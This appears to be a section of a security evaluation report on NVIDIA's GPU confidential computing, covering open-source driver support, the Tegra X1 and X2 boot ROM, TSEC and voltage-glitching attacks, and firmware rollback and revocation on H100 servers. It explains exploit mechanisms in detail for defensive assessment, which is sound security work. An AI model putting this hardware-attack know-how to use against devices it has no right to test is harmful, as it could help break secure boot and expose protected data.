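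By June, the code ready for Linux 7.2 could identify one Hopper chip (GH100) and two Blackwell chips (GB100 and GB202). *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* (Larabel, 2026) reports that the code also included the FSP boot path and the Chain of Trust message. Other changes added bounds checks to the code that reads the VBIOS, so that a malformed image is less likely to make the driver read the wrong memory.

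In June 2026, Nova still lacked basic connections between its parts. On 29 June, Krummrich (2026) accepted patches that let Nova-DRM call Nova-Core. For Linux 7.3, the developers reorganised the GSP boot code and improved support for Hopper and Blackwell, according to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support*.

Support for sharing a GPU between virtual machines is arriving more slowly. In *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, Maldonado (2026) reported in November that part of it would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. Neither Larabel nor Open Source For You lists GPU-CC among Nova's additions, so a customer who needs GPU-CC should plan to use NVIDIA's own driver.

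Hopper GPUs such as the H100 get less outside testing than consumer GPUs because far fewer people can experiment on them. Thousands of hobbyists can find bugs on gaming cards, but there are no consumer Hopper cards, and most developers of NVK, an open-source graphics driver that works with nouveau, have no Hopper hardware. Collabora's *mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for nouveau users* therefore warns that NVK's Hopper support is untested.

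Researchers can study the FSP more cheaply on an RTX card with the GB202 chip. They can use the card to test how the FSP responds to an altered Chain of Trust message, but they would have to repeat any important test on an H100 or a data-centre Blackwell GPU, because the firmware and settings may differ.

### Where the public documentation comes from

In July 2025, an engineer at NVIDIA, which designed Falcon, contributed the Linux kernel's description of it. Fernandes (2025) explains in the patch that all the information comes from public sources, such as documents, NVIDIA's open kernel driver OpenRM, and the code of nouveau, a driver whose developers outside NVIDIA had reverse engineered Falcon.

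Fernandes doesn't explain this choice, but NVIDIA may find it easier to approve a description that contains only public information. The page therefore adds nothing new about NVIDIA's internal specifications, although an NVIDIA engineer would be well placed to notice an obvious mistake.

These sources may not be independent. If nouveau's code and the kernel documentation agree on how Falcon works, the documentation's description may have come from nouveau. A test on the hardware, or a statement from NVIDIA based on its internal design, would be better confirmation.

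This origin may also help explain why the Falcon page conflicts with the Tegra X1 research on non-secure mode. Someone with NVIDIA's internal specification could probably settle the conflict.

Mesa's developers no longer update the command names that envytools worked out. NVK instead uses header files that NVIDIA publishes, and Mesa points developers to NVIDIA's open kernel driver for examples. Names from the manufacturer are more reliable than guesses from a trace, but developers now depend on which names NVIDIA chooses to publish.

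For GPU-CC, the documented parts are mainly those a driver has to use. A driver needs the message format to start the FSP's checks, so Nova's source has to contain that format, but it doesn't need the code that checks the signature. Anyone can therefore learn what to send to the FSP and in which order the boot stages run, but the FSP could still have a flaw that no driver developer would need to know about.

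### Where these methods stop

The old methods still work on an H100, with narrower results:

| Method | On a GPU without signed firmware | On an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace register accesses | Captures most of the driver's control of the hardware | Misses what the GSP does inside the GPU |
| Replay messages with changes | Shows which values matter | Shows which changes the firmware accepts |
| Disassemble firmware | Works once someone knows the instruction set | Works only on code that NVIDIA has not encrypted |
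| Run replacement firmware | Tests the developer's understanding | Fails if signature checks work |

A disassembler cannot decode encrypted code, even if it supports the right instruction set. Heavy secure code can stay encrypted until the Falcon's boot ROM decrypts it, so a trace of the upload may capture only the encrypted version.

A boot ROM may be unreadable even without encryption. Normally, a researcher who gets code running on a processor can use that code to copy the ROM, one word at a time, into memory that the host can read. Execute-only ROM prevents this by letting the processor fetch instructions from the ROM but not load them as data. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA whether the boot ROMs in the FSP and GSP have this protection, which would make an undisclosed flaw harder for both an attacker and a customer's reviewer to find.

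Debug access would avoid some of these obstacles, because a debug port lets engineers pause a processor, read its memory and run one instruction at a time. But a GPU passes attestation only with its debug facilities disabled, so a researcher with an ordinary H100 can't expect to study the FSP this way. NVIDIA could give a reviewer a development GPU with debugging enabled, along with firmware that matches the production version.

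AI is making it much easier to study the code that outsiders can copy. In late November 2026, a project led by Eric Hartford released nvdriver, the unofficial driver behind the V100 test. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes how the project's developers used AI-assisted reverse engineering to write this replacement for NVIDIA's main kernel driver. Existing CUDA programs can use nvdriver without changes.

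For most GPU generations, the developers checked their Rust code against NVIDIA's machine code in a CPU emulator, without running it on a GPU. This can show that two versions of a driver calculate the same results, but not how the GPU's firmware will respond. InsiderLLM found reports that the firmware never started on one Turing card and one Ada card. Those reports concerned version 0.1, and version 0.2 has since expanded the start-up code.

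nvdriver still loads NVIDIA's firmware, which its installer takes from the official driver package. Signature checks prevent the developers from replacing that firmware on newer GPUs, however well they understand it. But a signature doesn't stop anyone from reading an unencrypted file. If GSP-RM turns out to be readable, a large customer could pay for an AI-assisted search for flaws without waiting for NVIDIA to publish the source. Attackers can do the same, so the customer shouldn't count the lack of source code as protection.

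## What the Tegra X1 failures show

Closed code did not protect the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch. Outsiders extracted its boot ROM and found flaws in it, then broke the TSEC, the Falcon-based security coprocessor that Nintendo used to regain control of the console. The H100 is a different product and faces different attackers, but its security also starts from a boot ROM and signed firmware. The causes of the Tegra failures are public, so an evaluator can ask what NVIDIA has since done about each one.

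| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers extract a Switch root key through the boot ROM's wake-up code |
| April 2018 | A flaw in the boot ROM's USB recovery mode becomes public |
| November 2018 | Nintendo's update 6.2.0 moves part of the boot to the TSEC |
| February 2019 | Two researchers defeat the ROM that checks signatures inside the TSEC |
| August 2021 | A glitching study of the next chip, the Tegra X2, appears |
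| November 2021 | The TSEC researchers publish, and NVIDIA issues a security notice |
| December 2025 | Another researcher presents a USB recovery flaw in the Tegra X2 |

### An unchecked length in the boot ROM

The Tegra X1's boot processor, a small Arm core, runs the boot ROM before the main CPU starts. If the ROM finds no valid boot loader, or if someone requests recovery mode at power-on, the chip enters that mode and waits for commands over USB. Factories use this mode to install a device's first software. On finished products, the ROM accepts only signed commands.

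Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, described a flaw in this mode and named it Fusée Gelée (CVE-2018-6242). The mistake was in the code for routine USB requests, which the ROM handles before it checks any signature.

When a computer asks a USB device for its status, it also states the maximum number of bytes it will accept. The device should copy only the bytes it has ready, up to that maximum. A status reply is two bytes long, but for certain requests the ROM copied the full maximum, which an attacker could set as high as 65,535 bytes.

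The copy ran past the end of its buffer and into the stack, where the processor keeps the addresses it will return to. Much of the copied data came from a recovery command that the attacker had just sent, because the ROM stored such commands before checking their signatures. The attacker could therefore replace the return addresses and run any code. The signature algorithm was sound, but the attacker took control before the ROM used it.

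Temkin found none of the usual defences against such an overrun. The ROM had no stack canary, a known value stored beside the return addresses that software checks to detect whether they have been overwritten. It also let the processor run data as code. The attack happened before the ROM blocked access to its own contents and the secrets in the fuses, so the attacker could read both.

The same ROM had a flaw in its wake-up code. In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, plutooo reports using a bug in that code in 2017 to extract a root key from the Switch. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019) explains that the ROM restored the state of the chip's encryption engine after sleep without properly verifying it.

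### Disclosure and the devices affected

Temkin planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or sooner if someone else released a working attack. A group called Team Xecuter was already advertising a product that seemed to use the same or a similar flaw, and Temkin argued that users needed to know what such groups knew. According to Cisco (2018), the flaw became public on 24 April, more than seven weeks before the planned date. A second team, fail0verflow, described it in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*.

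Temkin believed the flaw affected all Tegra chips before the X2, whatever software they ran. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242*, the US government's entry for the flaw, refers only to "some" Tegra processors released before 2016. Affected products included the Switch, NVIDIA's own 2015 SHIELD TV and several from Cisco.

NVIDIA published a notice within days. Toradex, which makes Tegra-based computer modules, summarised the notice in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018), writing that someone with physical access to the USB port could bypass secure boot. Toradex added that the flaw could not be exploited remotely and mattered only to customers who used secure boot, and that it planned no action.

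That answer was reasonable for a module inside a locked factory cabinet. It didn't help Nintendo, because secure boot on a Switch is meant to restrict the owner, who can always use the USB port. GPU-CC also has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner.

### Why shipped chips kept the flaw

Small mistakes in the Tegra X1's ROM can be corrected with short patches stored in fuses, which the ROM applies as it starts. But according to Temkin, burning the fuse that marks a device as a finished product also blocks access to the patch fuses. This stops attackers from patching the ROM, but it also stopped NVIDIA and Nintendo from doing so.

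New units were easier to protect. Temkin recommended adding a patch at the factory to limit the length of USB replies, and expected some manufacturers to move to a revised chip. Later Switches contain one, the Tegra X1+.

Cisco released a software update that permanently disables recovery mode on products it had already sold. Recovery mode stays disabled even if the customer later goes back to an older version. The flaw is still in the ROM, but an attacker can't reach it over USB. Cisco doesn't explain how the update works, but it probably burns a fuse that was still accessible, since ordinary software settings would not survive a downgrade.

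Disabling recovery mode makes a broken device harder to repair. In *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, Lu (2022) revived a SHIELD TV that no longer started. The normal recovery commands needed a signature that only NVIDIA could make, so Lu used Fusée Gelée instead.

### Moving the Switch's secrets to the TSEC

By late 2018, Nintendo had sold millions of consoles with a boot ROM that nobody could repair. It restored its control with update 6.2.0, which used the TSEC, a security processor already on the chip. NVIDIA had designed the TSEC mainly for HDCP, which protects video on its way to a screen. The TSEC had its own memory and signature check, and it could read and write the boot processor's memory.

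The new boot sequence worked like this:

1. The boot processor loads the TSEC's firmware and starts it.
2. The TSEC checks the state of the chip and halts the boot processor.
3. It decrypts the next boot loader with secrets that only signed TSEC code can use.
4. It restarts the boot processor at the start of that boot loader.

An attacker who had taken over the boot ROM lost control at step 2. Skipping the TSEC didn't help, because the boot loader would stay encrypted. plutooo thinks this defense would have been "the greatest comeback in video game security history" if the TSEC had not had so many flaws of its own.

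### Genuine firmware in a false environment

The TSEC's firmware checked registers elsewhere on the chip to confirm that Nintendo's software had started it. It read them through the chip's memory system, where a unit called the SMMU can translate the addresses that devices use. The researchers already controlled the processors that configure the SMMU.

hexkyz and SciresM describe how the researchers redirected the TSEC's addresses to ordinary memory filled with the values its firmware expected. The firmware passed its own checks, decrypted the boot loader into memory the researchers could read, and gave up its keys as well. The firmware was genuine and unaltered, but the attacker had supplied everything it looked at.

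Update 7.0.0 stopped this a couple of months later. Heavy secure code, the most privileged kind on a Falcon, can bypass the SMMU and read real memory directly. The new firmware did so and added more checks. Update 6.2.0 failed because its firmware did not use this bypass, which the hardware already supported.

### A valid signature on flawed code

The researchers also found a way into heavy secure mode itself, through a signed program that had been part of the TSEC's firmware since before 6.2.0. To check that an earlier, unsigned stage is intact, this program copies that stage into data memory. It takes the number of bytes to copy from an unsigned table.

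The mistake was similar to the one in the USB code. An attacker could enter a false size and overrun the stack. The researchers could then choose return addresses that made the processor run short pieces of NVIDIA's signed program in an order NVIDIA never intended, a technique called return-oriented programming.

A smaller bug made this easier. The program calculated the correct hash for whatever first stage it received, compared it with the expected value, and then left the calculated hash in memory. An attacker could read that hash and use it to make an altered first stage pass the check. hexkyz found this bug in January 2018 but didn't think it was useful at the time.

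Fixing the program would not have ended the danger, because the old version still has a valid signature. vbe0201 points out in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that the TSEC cannot revoke signatures. An attacker who controls the boot process can therefore load the old program instead of the fixed one.

The way the TSEC makes keys added to the problem. A signed program can derive a key *K* by encrypting its own signature *σ* with a hardware secret *s*:

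*K* = AES*ₛ*(*σ*)

NVIDIA meant this to keep programs apart, since each program's signature gives it a different key. But a corrected program has a new signature *σ′*, and therefore a new key *K′*, so it can't decrypt anything that depends on *K*. The manufacturer has to keep using the old program or re-encrypt the data. Anyone who can exploit the old program can still get *K*.

The researchers then found two design flaws in the signature check:

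- The host could choose one input to the calculation that produced the signing key. With the right choice, the result matched a value that a signed program could read out. The researchers learned a signing key that the chip would accept and could sign their own code.
- The signature did not cover the setting that told the chip whether to decrypt a program. With the wrong setting, the chip approved a genuine program but ran it as scrambled instructions. In some cases these led to the attacker's code, which could then derive the genuine program's keys.

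SciresM used the second flaw to extract the keys from update 7.0.0 without finding a bug in its new boot program. They had discovered the flaw less than 24 hours before Nintendo released the update.

### Defeating a ROM that nobody could read

Update 8.1.0 fixed all the firmware flaws the researchers knew about. By then, hexkyz and SciresM had an attack on the Falcon's secure boot ROM, the code that checks signatures for heavy secure mode.

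This ROM is execute-only, so they could not read it, but they noticed that it kept its working data in memory that ordinary code could use beforehand. It also did not wait for unfinished DMA transfers. A transfer that began before the signature check could therefore change the ROM's data while the check was running.

The researchers never saw the ROM's code. Debugging features that still partly worked in heavy secure mode showed them which ROM addresses the processor had reached. They worked out the rest by trial and error, which took about 300 to 400 hours of their combined time in February 2019. Execute-only memory slowed them down, but an evaluator shouldn't expect it to stop a determined attacker.

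The results went well beyond one version of Nintendo's firmware:

| What the researchers recovered | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Keys from updates 6.2.0, 7.0.0 and 8.1.0 | Decrypting the protected boot software |
| The TSEC's official signing key | Signing new heavy secure programs |
| The signing key of the GPU's power-management Falcon | Doing the same on another processor |
| The TSEC's underlying hardware secrets | Calculating its keys without the chip |

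plutooo recovered the underlying secrets separately, by lowering the chip's voltage.

hexkyz and SciresM say the ROM flaw affects every Falcon with a cryptographic unit and that NVIDIA can't fix it in existing chips. They published on 19 November 2021. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2021) has the same date, which suggests that the two sides had coordinated. Almost three years had passed since the researchers found the flaw.

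MITRE's *CVE-2021-23201* records that a user with elevated privileges could generate valid microcode by loading and exploiting a vulnerable version. It lists the Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing GPUs and four generations of Tegra. NVD's *CVE-2021-23217* describes a related attack that uses DMA and closely resembles the attack on the ROM.

These flaws were also present in data-centre hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23219* (2021), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a third flaw from the group. Its product list includes NVIDIA's DGX-1 and DGX-2 servers and the DGX Station A100. The DGX Station A100 has Ampere GPUs, but MITRE's list for the first flaw ends at Turing. An evaluator of an Ampere system should ask NVIDIA which list is right.

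INCIBE scores the flaw 4.1 out of 10, or medium severity. That may be fair for a desktop PC, where someone with elevated privileges can already do a lot of damage. But in GPU-CC, the attacker is a host administrator who has those privileges from the start. Customers should therefore read NVIDIA's bulletins with this attacker in mind rather than rely on the score.

### Glitching the Tegra X1

A voltage glitch is a form of fault injection in which an attacker very briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage at a chosen moment.

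The Tegra X1's ROM normally blocks access to its own code before it hands control to the next program. Several teams used a glitch to skip the instruction that sets this lock and then copied the ROM. Others skipped the signature check.

Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues glitched a Tegra X1 development kit that anyone could buy. They then began writing an emulator to help them understand the ROM, and found the USB flaw before the emulator was finished. Although the glitch required opening the device and soldering carefully, it led them to a flaw that could be exploited with only a USB cable.

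plutooo's attack on the TSEC did not need soldering either. The Tegra X1's main CPU can tell a separate power chip to change its voltage, so plutooo used software to lower it. At one setting the chip seemed stable, but the TSEC's AES engine gave wrong answers. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and small errors in the last two produce outputs that reveal information about the key. A few thousand faulty outputs were enough to calculate the secrets.

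For GPU-CC, this is the most worrying of the Tegra glitching attacks because a remote attacker could try a similar attack. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA whether the host, the driver or the baseboard management controller can lower an H100's voltage while GPU-CC is on, and what voltage limits the hardware enforces.

### The Tegra X2 study

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the next chip, the Tegra X2, had the same weakness. Tesla used the X2 in its Autopilot computers, and Mercedes used it in infotainment systems.

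The researchers removed capacitors that smooth the voltage from an NVIDIA development module, then soldered on a transistor that could briefly connect the supply to ground. A programmable chip reset the X2, triggered the transistor after a set delay and repeated this with different delays.

First the researchers had to show that glitches affected the boot processor at all. NVIDIA lets device makers replace a later boot stage, so the researchers wrote one that kept adding numbers and printing the results. Glitches made some of the results wrong.

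The same boot stage could read the unprotected beginning of the ROM, where the researchers found an undocumented loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader accepts a program over a serial connection and checks it for transmission errors but not for a signature. Fuses turn it off in products, but a single wrong branch during the fuse check would turn it back on.

They didn't know exactly when the ROM checked the fuses. If the check could happen at any point in a window of length *w*, and they tried delays *d* apart, they needed *w*/*d* attempts lasting *w*/2 on average. The time for one full search was therefore:

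*T* = *w*² / 2*d*

With the original window *w*, the search time *T* was about 8.5 days. Finding a signal that the chip sends only after the fuse check made the window 39 times shorter. Because *T* is proportional to the square of *w*, the search became about 1,500 times faster and took roughly 8 minutes.

The attack first worked after about eight hours of repeated searches. Once the researchers knew the right delay, they could repeat the attack in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. They extracted the whole boot ROM and its keys and decrypted NVIDIA's next boot stage. They argue that an attacker could hide a small circuit in a product to repeat the glitch every time the product starts.

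NVIDIA reproduced the experiment and confirmed that fault injection affected the X2 and earlier chips. It said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the circuit board with epoxy or metal shielding and building capacitors into it. Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs to break only one chip could move it to a custom board.

While looking for documentation, the researchers also found leaked source code for the Tegra X1+ boot ROM. It contained most of the software defences they recommend, such as testing an important condition twice. The X2's ROM lacked these defences. When a condition is tested twice, an attacker has to glitch both tests. If one glitch succeeds with probability *p*, two independent glitches both succeed with probability *p*². With *p* = 1/1,000 and one attempt per second, the average wait would rise from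 about 17 minutes to nearly 12 days.

### Another USB flaw in the Tegra X2

Temkin had expected the X2 to be free of Fusée Gelée, but it had a different flaw in the same part of the ROM. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze describes using fault injection to copy the ROM from an X2 development kit. The copy revealed a USB recovery flaw that affects every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot hardware.

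Red Hot Cyber reports that an attacker needs access to a USB interface and that NVIDIA can't fix the flaw with a software update. As on the X1, one hardware attack on a development kit exposed a flaw that attackers can use on ordinary products without glitching the chip.

A boot ROM flaw can also stay hidden for years. NVIDIA introduced the X2 in January 2016, and Katze presented the flaw almost ten years later.

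### Comparing the causes with Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA has a later countermeasure for each cause of the Tegra failures, but outsiders can confirm only some of them.

| Cause on Tegra chips | Later countermeasure | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked lengths in ROM | Memory-safe SPARK code in portions of boot ROMs | Nothing about a particular ROM |
| Old signed code still runs | Fuse records of revoked firmware, and versions in attestation reports | Reported versions, and whether a GPU accepts a given old file |
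| Firmware relies on memory the attacker controls | Private copies of code, firewalls and encrypted traffic | Much of the traffic, but not the checks inside the chip |
| One AES key both makes and checks signatures | RSA signatures | The RSA fields in the driver's messages |
| Glitching | Fault countermeasures that NVIDIA has not described | Only what an attack on a real GPU reveals |

Fusée Gelée was possible because the Tegra X1's boot ROM copied data without checking its length. SPARK's prover would have rejected that copy, but NVIDIA has not said whether the FSP's boot ROM uses SPARK. The owner of an H100 can overwrite the flash memory that holds the FSP's firmware, so this boot ROM has to read a possibly hostile file before it can check the signature. An evaluator should ask NVIDIA whether it has formally verified the code that reads this file.

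Another question is whether the ROM accepts input in any other way, such as through a factory recovery or test mode. The hidden loader in the X2 shows that the public documentation may not mention such a mode.

**Old signed code.** H100 attestation reports include measurements of the fuses that record revoked firmware, so the GPU apparently has a way to refuse old versions. An owner could test this by trying to start an older GSP-FMC that NVIDIA says it has revoked. If the GPU runs it, the customer has to rely on the attestation report to detect the old version.

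The attestation report makes the H100 an important improvement over the Switch, where a key from old firmware was enough to decrypt protected software. On the H100, the certificate for such a key shows that the firmware is old, so the customer can refuse to send any model weights.

This protection depends on the secret in the fuses not leaking. An attacker who extracted it, as plutooo did with the TSEC's secret, might be able to calculate the attestation key for any firmware version.

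A malicious host can change the contents of system memory on an H100 server, much as the Switch researchers did. Encrypted traffic and private copies of firmware limit what this achieves, but the host can still forge SEC2's completion signals, so some of the software acts on information the host controls.

Because 6.2.0 did not use the TSEC's bypass, an evaluator should ask both which protections the chip has and which ones the installed firmware turns on.

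The move from AES signatures to RSA is the easiest change to confirm, because the driver's messages to the FSP contain an RSA public key and signature. But RSA doesn't protect the GPU's own identity key, which has to stay secret inside the chip.

**Glitching.** Bittner and colleagues mention an NVIDIA patent for a circuit that lets one part of a chip monitor another part's voltage, but the patent doesn't show that the H100 has such a circuit. They also warn that neither glitch detection nor repeated checks can stop every glitch. A customer who needs stronger evidence should ask NVIDIA for the results of fault-injection tests on the exact GPU.

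The attack on the Falcon's secure boot ROM does not automatically apply to Hopper, whose main security processors use RISC-V cores. But NVIDIA issued its 2021 notice before Hopper went on sale, so Hopper's absence from the list does not show that it is unaffected. NVIDIA's driver code still supports controllers that can run both Falcon and RISC-V programs. An evaluator should ask whether any processor on the GPU still contains the vulnerable Falcon ROM and, if so, what it can access.

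### Differences between a console and a data-centre GPU

The Switch researchers owned their consoles, so they could open them, solder to them and crash them thousands of times. The owner of an H100 server can do the same, at the risk of damaging a much more expensive device, but an intruder with only remote access to a cloud host can't.

NVIDIA's threat model distinguishes between basic and sophisticated physical attacks, and voltage glitching could count as either. Bittner and colleagues used cheap, readily available equipment, but they had to modify the circuit board. A customer who doesn't trust the provider's staff should ask NVIDIA whether it considers glitching in scope.

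Some TSEC secrets are the same in every Switch, so extracting them from one console exposed them for all consoles. Each H100, by contrast, has its own identity key, so extracting one GPU's key should not reveal another's.

An attacker may need the identity key from only one H100. With it, they could sign false reports for any number of unprotected machines until NVIDIA revoked that GPU's certificate. Someone selling modified consoles needs an attack that works reliably on each customer's device, but an attacker trying to extract one GPU's key could spend months on it and accept a very low success rate.

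Attackers' motives also differ. Many of the Tegra researchers wanted to run their own software, repair devices or solve a difficult puzzle, and they published what they found. Katze started work after hearing that Magic Leap was shutting down the servers its headsets needed for activation. Someone stealing a valuable AI model would have good reason to keep a working attack secret.

Even the hobbyists kept some attacks private for years. hexkyz and SciresM had broken the Falcon ROM by early 2019, but other users of that ROM had no public warning until November 2021. So the lack of a published attack on the H100's FSP isn't strong evidence that nobody has one.

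## Preparing for a firmware or boot ROM flaw in a data-centre GPU

A GPU-CC customer should plan for a flaw in the security processors before anyone announces one. The right response depends mainly on where the flaw is. NVIDIA can replace most of the GPU's firmware but not its boot ROMs, and different people install different firmware updates.

### Who can fix each part

| Place of the flaw | Who fixes it | Can a malicious host bring back the old version? | Does the GPU's report show the version? |
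|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Nobody, on chips already sold | The flaw never goes away | No |
| FSP firmware in flash | NVIDIA signs it and the server's operator installs it | Yes, unless the GPU refuses old versions | Probably, through the VBIOS version and measurements |
| GSP-FMC and GSP-RM | NVIDIA ships them with the driver, and whoever builds the CVM's image installs them | Possibly, by swapping the files in shared memory | Yes, through the driver version and measurements |
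| External root of trust | NVIDIA signs the firmware and the operator installs it | Unclear | No, it has certificates of its own |
| Kernel driver | Whoever builds the CVM's image | Yes, by starting an old image | No, the CPU's evidence has to cover it |

Fixes to the flash memory depend on the operator. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its eight-GPU DGX H100 and H200 servers explains that the operator has to download firmware by hand and update the whole GPU tray together, not one GPU alone. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the tray needs a cold reset before the new firmware takes effect. The external root of trust needs a full power cut, so someone has to unplug every power supply or use a remotely switched power strip.

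Fixes to the GSP's firmware, by contrast, come with the driver. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording how a confidential system is set up, shows the driver inside the CVM and none on the host. A company that builds its own CVM image can therefore install a fixed GSP-RM without waiting for the cloud provider. Companies that depend on the provider's image should have a contract that specifies who rebuilds it and how quickly.

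The new driver doesn't stop the host from substituting old GSP files. Gu and colleagues found that these files are held in unprotected memory, and an old file still has a valid NVIDIA signature. Attestation should expose the swap. NVIDIA's verifier compares the driver version in the attestation report with that of the installed driver, then compares the measurements with the RIM. Old files should fail one of these checks, unless the flaw also lets the attacker forge reports.

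The GPU's report doesn't cover the external root of trust, a chip with its own certificate chain. Software can read that chain through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers (NVIDIA, 2026). Cloud customers rarely have access to this interface, so they would have to ask the provider to pass on the evidence.

### Stopping a return to old firmware

Operators sometimes have good reasons to go back to an older firmware version. NVIDIA (2025) explains how to force a downgrade in its update guide for the DGX B200, a Blackwell server. The operator sets the ForceUpdate flag on the baseboard management controller (BMC), installs the older package and clears the flag. GPU-CC assumes the attacker also controls the BMC, so only the GPU itself can reliably refuse the old firmware.

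Fuses make such a refusal possible. In a common design, each firmware release carries a security number *v*, and the fuses hold a minimum *f*. The chip starts the firmware only if:

*v* ≥ *f*

Suppose release 7 has a flaw and release 8 fixes it. After the operator installs release 8, burning another fuse raises *f* from 7 to 8, and the chip then rejects release 7 despite its valid signature. Nobody can lower *f* again. If *f* rose to 8 while release 7 was still in flash, the chip would no longer start.

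NVIDIA lists firmware revocation among the features it added with Turing and Ampere. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list it for Hopper and say the settings are in fuses. Neither source explains which firmware the fuses cover, who burns them or how many revocations a GPU has room for. An evaluator should ask about GSP-FMC in particular, since the host can supply an old copy without touching the flash.

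NVIDIA has drawn one such line for HGX, the eight-GPU board that many server makers use. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, rollback from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the rollback or that NVIDIA won't help with it. The first is more likely, because NVIDIA's *Known Issues* uses the same phrase for a downgrade of another chip that does fail. The owner of a spare server could settle the question by forcing 1.7.1 onto it, at the risk of disabling its GPUs.

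A permanent block on downgrades can also keep operators on a faulty release. Version 1.6.0 fixed two security flaws, but NVIDIA later reported that it raised the risk of a GPU dropping off the PCIe bus when the server's power was cycled. If 1.6.0 had blocked any return to 1.5.0, operators would have had to keep the faulty version until 1.7.0 fixed the problem. They should test a release on a few servers before installing one that they can't remove.

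### Revoked and held certificates

NVIDIA can also act without changing anything on the GPU, by revoking a certificate. If it revokes the certificate behind a RIM, that withdraws one driver or VBIOS version, and NVIDIA tells users to switch to a version it has not revoked. If it revokes a GPU's own certificate, it advises users to stop using that GPU and get a replacement.

Revocation reaches every customer who checks certificate status, but it doesn't prevent the GPU from running the old firmware. It also takes effect only when the verifier fetches the current status. Some verifiers cache NVIDIA's responses to reduce delay, and NVIDIA's Trust Outpost does this for isolated networks. If a verifier caches a response for 24 hours and NVIDIA revokes the certificate five minutes into that period, the certificate can pass for another 23 hours and 55 minutes.

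A hold is a revocation that NVIDIA can reverse. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, which documents the verifier's settings, says that a hold on a RIM certificate marks early-access software. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has found a flaw. The default policy still rejects a certificate on hold, because it accepts only the status "good".

A verifier that sees a certificate hold should release no keys and should record the certificate and version affected. The operator can then look up the version's RIM status in the compatibility matrix. If the company chose to try early-access software, it can continue with test data. If it didn't expect the hold, it should treat the version as revoked until NVIDIA explains why it was held. NVIDIA has explained holds only for RIM certificates, so a hold on a GPU's own certificate could mean that the GPU's key has leaked, and the company should stop sending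 work to that GPU.

The verifier's setting for allowing holds is a plain yes or no. A team might turn it on to try an early driver and forget to turn it off. If NVIDIA later put a production driver on hold because of a suspected flaw, the verifier would accept that too. A separate policy for test machines is safer. According to NVIDIA, the current attestation results give the revocation reason separately for the driver RIM, the VBIOS RIM and the GPU, so a key server can also make an exception for one named driver without accepting any other hold.

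### Firmware bulletins from 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA published four flaws in the firmware of its HGX boards in 2025:

| Published | Component | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | HGX management controller | Turn control of the BMC into control of this second controller | 8.1 | Hopper, fixed in 1.6.0 |
| March | GPU VBIOS | Disrupt the GPU from a tenant's account | 6.8 | Hopper 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, fixed in 1.6.0 |
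| September | GPU VBIOS | Set an unsafe level of debug access | 4.2 | Hopper up to 1.7.1 |
| September | NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs | Set an unsafe level of debug access | 4.2 | Hopper up to 1.7.1, Blackwell up to 1.2.0 |

The UAE Cyber Security Council summarised the March bulletin and its fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists code execution, information disclosure and tampering among the possible results of the management controller flaw. The score of 8.1 reflects the need for an attacker to first get administrative access to the BMC. In GPU-CC the attacker has that access from the start, so a customer should ask whether the management controller can do anything to a GPU that the GPU doesn't check for itself.

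The VBIOS flaw from March, by contrast, threatens the provider's service more than the tenant's secrets. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) describes a tenant who writes to an unsupported register and leaves the GPU in a bad state. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists the affected versions.

The September flaws have the lowest scores but bear most directly on what attestation is supposed to guarantee. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists denial of service as the possible result of the VBIOS flaw, and GCVE (2025) rates the NVSwitch flaw as having no effect on confidentiality. But a GPU should fail attestation if debugging is enabled, so a customer should ask NVIDIA whether the attestation report would have shown the unsafe setting.

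CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists affected Hopper versions up to 1.7.1, where the rollback limit begins. NVIDIA probably blocked the older versions because of these flaws, though it doesn't give a reason. Hopper customers who followed NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes already had 1.8.0. For Blackwell, the same notes named version 1.2.0, which the September records list as affected, so customers could meet NVIDIA's stated requirement for GPU-CC and still have firmware with known flaws.

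Bulletins give the version of the whole HGX package, such as 1.8.0, while attestation reports give the VBIOS version. NVIDIA's release notes match package 1.8.0 to VBIOS 96.00.D9 on the H100. A key server with that minimum would reject NVIDIA's sample report, which lists 96.00.9F.00.01, because the numbers are hexadecimal and 9F (159) is lower than D9 (217). The server needs a separate rule for each GPU model, because the minimum in the same notes is 96.00.D0 for the H20 and 96.00.5E for the H800.

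Two firmware flaws in the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small computer for AI developers, do not affect the H100. heise online's *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo* reports a critical flaw in a component called SROOT, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) records an out-of-bounds write in the system firmware, with a score of 8.2. The out-of-bounds write is still relevant to judging how NVIDIA develops firmware, because a proof in the SPARK programming language should rule out that kind of error. NVIDIA either had not proved the faulty code or had relied on an assumption that failed.

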